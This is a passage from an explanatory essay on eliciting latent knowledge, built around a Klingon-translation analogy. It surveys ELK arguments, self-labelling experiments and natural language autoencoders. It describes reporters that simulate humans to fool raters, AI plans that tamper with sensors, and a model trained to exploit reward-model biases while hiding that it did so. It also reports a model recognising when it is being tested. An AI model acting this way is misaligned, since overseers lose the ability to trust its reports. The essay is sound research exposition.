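The last row is the loosest match. An unaided English speaker would conclude almost nothing from a Klingon sentence, so a simulation of that speaker would mostly answer "I don't know". The closer equivalent is a translator that gives whatever answer raters prefer or, once there is a helper, whatever a person using the helper would conclude. The vault's owners can also collect plenty of simple cases with reliable labels, while the Klingon case starts with no checked translations. And the vault's search selects plans that look good, so it may favor situations that fool people, whereas nobody chooses Klingon sentences for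 that purpose.

ELK also leaves out part of what Christiano originally wanted. Christiano and colleagues focus on questions people already understand and do not require the model to explain unfamiliar concepts, such as the Klingons' frog-like animal.

### Why better-informed people may not be enough

An obvious improvement is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A human operator could tamper with the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. If the operator exploited one of a hundred software flaws, an observer might check three others and see nothing wrong. Training on the operator's labels would penalise a reporter that simulated this observer. But a reporter could avoid this penalty by simulating a more thorough person who checks all hundred flaws, and it would still miss tampering that depended on physics no human knows.

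Debate and amplification could extend what people know. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that both work and produce AI assistants that honestly teach people what they discover. They object that training may find useful patterns with much less computation than it takes to discover and explain them in terms people understand. As an example, they suggest that a future system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does could take much more computation to train than one that only predicts how proteins fold.

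Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs few resources beyond those used for the original predictor, because otherwise developers would have an incentive to skip it. With so few extra resources, even well-taught people might not learn everything the predictor has learned. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed people available, pass every test they could set, and still leave out what they had not learned. Christiano and colleagues accept that someone might refute this by showing that groups of people can learn anything a network can with similar resources.

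Imitative generalisation is meant to avoid this drawback by searching directly for the background knowledge that most improves human predictions. The obstacle to this is ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things and categories someone uses to describe the world, and the best predictive model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond". People could use the model to predict every frame of the footage and still not know how to find out whether the diamond was there.

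Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe, along with a program that turns it into video. People might eventually work out which parts of the code correspond to ordinary objects, and the right match might seem obvious once found. But a training method needs a way to identify that match for any model it might be used on.

The dictating helper is a simple version of the same problem. Its advantage of 0.5 per word could come from knowledge of Klingon that nobody knows how to express in English. Researchers have found shared representations across human languages, which suggests that present models are not this alien, at least for the gist of sentences. This is weaker evidence about models that know far more than humans, the case that worries Christiano and colleagues.

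A preference for simple reporters can select the wrong one, the human simulator, even though the direct translator doesn't have to reproduce all of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues show this with an example from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. They imagine people who see only the number of live cells in each block of a million and think in terms of moving objects, while the predictor tracks individual cells. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its size grows in proportion to the pattern. The human simulator stores only how people expect objects to behave, which grows more slowly, so it is the simpler reporter when the objects are large enough.

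The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for better ideas, and its *ELK prize results* (2022) describe 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. One popular approach was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI, for example by letting it reconstruct the predictor's internal state. This resembles back-translation and has a similar weakness. The reporter can pass information to the second AI through its choice of wording, or through its answers to questions people are unsure about, even if those answers are false.

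Another proposal assumed that a small change in the world should usually change the reporter's answers only slightly. If a thief raises a screen faster and faster, a human simulator's answer changes suddenly when the movement becomes too quick for the camera to catch, while a direct translator's does not. However, it is hard to measure from inside the predictor how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" changes its state only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes.

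These failures concern the worst case, where a method has to work however the predictor represents the world. They do not show that the methods would fail on an actual model. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### Which mapping is the right one?

A critic with a background in logic has raised a more basic objection. Training a reporter on human answers amounts to looking for a way to match English terms to parts of the predictor so that those answers come out "true", and a large predictor may allow many such matches. One match could link "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs, as long as the training sentences still came out true. Matched texts constrain a translator from both languages, but the predictor gives no signal when a match misinterprets its representations.

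More training examples would rule out some of these mappings. But a flexible reporter could work out which answer a person expects and construct an interpretation that makes that answer true. The critic would instead train reporters to imitate experts who study the inside of neural networks, and have those experts follow how each representation develops during training.

Christiano and colleagues had already conceded that they have no formal definition of what a model knows, and no precise account of what a direct translator should do in every case. They argue that clear failures are enough to make progress. A counterexample counts if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and evidently has the information to do better. For example, if the model predicts footage of a diamond because it predicts that a thief will leave a fake, the answer "the diamond is still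 in the room" counts as a counterexample.

This standard is good enough for rejecting a training method. It is less useful for showing that one works, because the absence of a clear failure does not mean the reporter has found the right mapping. Christiano and colleagues say it would already be significant progress to reach a point where people could reasonably disagree about what the model knew.

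Translating Klingon would soon produce cases where it is unclear whether an answer counts as a failure. Translating *torg* as "bread" when the model plainly treats it as an animal would be a clear failure, but translating it as "toad" instead of "frog" might not be. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar case in which people blame flu on miasma, or bad air, while an AI knows that viruses cause it. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the researchers would like the AI to say that miasma was present, since the word picks out a real pattern of illness. If someone poisoned the guests, the AI should say that miasma was not the cause. But the researchers would not treat a wrong answer as a clear failure, because the human concept is too poorly defined. Many words in an alien language would probably fit English concepts just as poorly.

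## What experiments show about getting models to say what they know

Worst-case arguments don't establish how real models behave. A few months before the ELK report, Christiano turned the translation problem into an experiment that researchers could run on existing models by replacing Klingon with a language that some people speak.

### A test with French

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano imagines a model such as GPT-3 that predicts both English and French text. Trainers want it to answer English questions about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar against a textbook and its answers about word meanings against a dictionary, but he assumes they can't check its answers about tone, such as whether the writer is angry or sad. They fine-tune the model on grammar and definitions, then ask it about tone. Bilingual people, whom the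 trainers did not consult about tone during training, judge the answers.

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives plausible answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

A tick means that training selects for that behaviour. Tone has a tick in the top row because tone helps the model predict the next word, so the model must know something about it. The open question is whether training for all the ticked cells also produces accurate answers about tone.

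Christiano guessed that it wouldn't if training covered only the top and bottom rows, so he proposed adding the middle row. Someone who can't judge the tone of a French sentence can still see that a dictionary definition of *en colère* doesn't answer a question about the author's mood. Trainers can penalise such answers, as well as those that contradict the literal meaning of the sentence. The model then has to either tell the truth about tone or make up something convincing. Since it already has to tell the truth about grammar and definitions, telling the truth about everything might be the easiest policy to learn. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at roughly 50%.

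A commenter on the forum, who was more than 80% confident of a negative result, thought that training for plausibility might hide errors without removing their cause, since many systems trained to look right had learned to do so while being wrong. Christiano replied that each additional check eliminates some wrong policies. Eventually only policies that could pass any check would be left, and telling the truth might be the easiest of those to learn. The checks would also teach the model what people mean by "tone". The commenter still thought a model could be coherent but arbitrarily inaccurate. This objection is stronger for Klingon than for French, because French shares many words with English, and English speakers can use them to think of checks.

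A run could succeed only because the model imitates what it has read, since ordinary training text contains far more honest answers to questions about French than convincing nonsense. Christiano suggested avoiding this with a model that plays a game such as Go or StarCraft and has to explain what is happening in it. He also didn't expect GPT-3 to follow the instrumental policy, so a failure would probably have come from more mundane problems with generalisation. Models in 2026 are far stronger, so a failure now would be harder to interpret.

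Another commenter warned that the result would probably be a matter of degree. Fine-tuning on correct answers about tone also teaches the model more about tone, so that model should do somewhat better than one trained for plausibility, even if both are honest. Christiano said he would tentatively call it a negative result if 10% of answers were coherent but wrong after fine-tuning on correct answers and 17% were after training for plausibility.

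No one appears to have published an experiment using this design on translation. The closest experiments replace explanations with simpler outputs or read the model's internal states directly.

### Labels a model generates itself

Collin Burns and colleagues began one line of this research in 2022 by searching a model's internal states for signs of truth without using any labelled examples. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead have the model label a set of claims as true or false, and then fine-tune it on its own labels. They choose the labels that give the highest value of

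U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions.

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. Suppose the claims are solutions to arithmetic problems. If the labels separate correct solutions from faulty ones, a model that can recognise good arithmetic can predict each label easily, which it can't do if the labels are random. But labels are also easy to predict if they are all "true", so the second term penalises contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to the same problem.

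Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so the search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time and mostly keeps changes that raise the score.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3 models without human labels and came very close to the results of training on correct labels. Their models reached 77.0% accuracy at judging solutions to maths problems, compared with 78.1% for models trained on correct labels. On a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. They also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average it matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

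In one of their tests, as in the Klingon case, the model is better at the task than the people who would normally label the data. The task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, while the model trained on its own labels was right 80% of the time, about as often as when it was trained on correct labels. The researchers could measure this accuracy because the bloggers had stated their gender, but nobody could check the Klingon translations in a similar way.

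Wen and colleagues also made a second set of labels that was as accurate as the model's self-generated labels but had its errors in random places. The model did worse with the second set. The researchers suspect this is because the self-generated labels fit the model's own understanding better. This bears on honesty because an honest translation should also reflect the model's understanding, including its mistakes.

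The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing available to the model indicated this odd preference, and the method did no better than guessing.

For Klingon, the model could label proposed translations as right or wrong, under a rule that two incompatible translations of a sentence can't both be right. Labels that follow a single concept would score higher. That concept might be accuracy, but it might also be what an English speaker would accept, which is just as coherent and which the model probably understands very well. The method also produces only labels, whereas an honest translation needs explanations.

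### When truth is not the most obvious pattern

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when another concept is more prominent than truth. It compares unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard generalisation, which means training a model on easy questions with known answers in the hope that honesty carries over to hard ones. The easy questions asked which of two numbers was larger. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 judged claims without writing out any reasoning.

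In the first challenge, the researchers added a distracting note saying that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method sorted them mainly by whether they leaned left or right.

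This is a simple version of the worry about Klingon, that a translator could track what people believe instead of what is true. Here, a hint of someone's opinion was enough to shift the labels towards that opinion.

The second challenge was an unbalanced set of examples. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on sets in which all or 99% of the sequences were safe. They measured the probability that a method would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. Only easy-to-hard generalisation with the larger model exceeded 0.75, reaching 0.87. That method wasn't trained on the unbalanced examples, but it needs some questions with known answers, which the Klingon case lacks.

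The third challenge was questions that have no definite answer. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements. A good method should score the political judgements near the middle, so nearly all the variation in scores should come from the maths. For every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method, less than 60% of the variation came from the maths. According to the team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), one method classified all the liberal answers as correct. This is a serious failing for translation, where the model has to say when it doesn't know.

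Combining many predictors, or mixing the two approaches, helped in some tests but not reliably. The study left out methods that fine-tune the model, so it didn't test Wen and colleagues' full procedure, but it did test a method that needs less computation and produces labels of similar accuracy. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their datasets are unrealistic. Most worryingly, they point out that they could see these failures only because they had the correct answers. A failure could go unnoticed in the situations where people most need such methods.

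### Turning internal states into text

A different approach is to translate the model's internal states. As a language model reads text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an activation, that changes from layer to layer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to translate activations into English and back. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short explanation z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces the average of

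‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is.

The verbaliser initially writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on activations paired with Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that produced them. After this step, the explanations account for 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raises that to 60–80%.

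The round trip resembles back-translation, with activations in place of Klingon. It has the same weakness, since the reconstructor could learn to turn "toad" back into the activation for a frog. The ordinary understanding of English that both copies start with works against this, as does a penalty on the verbaliser for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

The summaries are a kind of matched text, and nobody could write them for Klingon. Developers could train the two copies on English and then use the verbaliser on Klingon activations, hoping that the model represents both languages similarly enough. Given findings on shared representations, the verbaliser might convey the gist of a sentence but get the details wrong.

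### Does a good reconstruction mean a true description?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their order or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the information was not hidden in the exact wording. The explanations could still be false, though, because a false claim keeps its meaning when it is paraphrased or translated.

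Another check gives better evidence on whether the words in an explanation carry their ordinary meaning. Given the first line of a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation of its activation at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the explanation to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house". This edit should not have worked if "rabbit" had been a code for something else.

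Even so, the explanations contain many false details. One explanation, for a text about Korean historical records, mentioned a chronicle that the text never named. Broad themes were more often right than specifics, and statements repeated in the explanations of neighbouring words were more reliable. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. A later study, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), repeated the method on three open models and found that false statements became more common as reconstruction improved, although the explanations also became more useful for prediction.

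*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) helps explain how both can happen by pointing out that a reconstruction can depend on a false statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a sign of this when they deleted statements one at a time. Removing true statements hurt the reconstruction most on average, but removing false ones related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated ones. A false statement can carry useful information if it is close to the truth. "Toad" may bring the reconstructor closer to an activation representing a frog than "some small animal" would, in which case training rewards a confident error over a vague but true description.

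Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Denamganaï (2026) tested this on one publicly released pair of models in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. The test used the reconstructor instead of a human judge. The reconstructor could compare each explanation with the real activation, which should make its task easier than a human's, since people can't read activations.

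The correct explanation beat explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then changed a single statement in each explanation so that it contradicted the conversation. The original beat the edited version only 60.2% of the time, which is compatible with the 50% expected from guessing, given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. The test is small, and it assumes that the unedited explanations were true. But it covered only facts that anyone could look up in the conversation, which ought to be the easiest kind. Telling "frog" from "toad" in Klingon would depend on the same sort of distinction, which the reconstructor barely made.

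### Knowledge that the model does not volunteer

Readers can easily catch false details about an English text by reading it. The explanations matter more for learning what the model knows but doesn't write, and the evidence on that is more encouraging.

In the best-controlled test, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in the systems that score AI answers, then trained it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to discover the underlying motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the model's training data succeeded 12–15% of the time when they could use the verbaliser's explanations, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Some explanations named the Oxford study, even though the researchers hadn't trained the verbaliser on those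 documents.

That is close to eliciting latent knowledge, except that people had planted the knowledge and could recognise it when it appeared. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the altered model, so it already had the knowledge in its weights. The choice of layer mattered too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them, so an auditor who didn't already know the answer might have stopped before finding it.

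In another case, nobody knew beforehand why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to questions in English. The explanations showed the model representing the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied, and before any obvious clue in the question. The researchers suspected that in some training examples, someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them. So the explanations can reveal something new, but the researchers needed independent evidence from the training data to confirm it.

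Anthropic reports signs that Claude recognised it was being tested on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect the belief, for example by making test questions more realistic. The signs generally moved in the expected direction. This supports comparisons between conditions, but it doesn't show that any single explanation is true or that 26% is the right figure. Researchers could run a similar check on Klingon by replacing a word in a sentence and seeing whether the explanation changes, but they would need to know what the new word means to predict the right change.

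Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved towards work with nearer-term safety benefits. One reason, according to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that newer Claude models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. When Anthropic introduced the autoencoders in May 2026, it said it tries to confirm their results with independent methods before fully trusting them, and that the autoencoders cost too much to use for monitoring a model at large scale during training.
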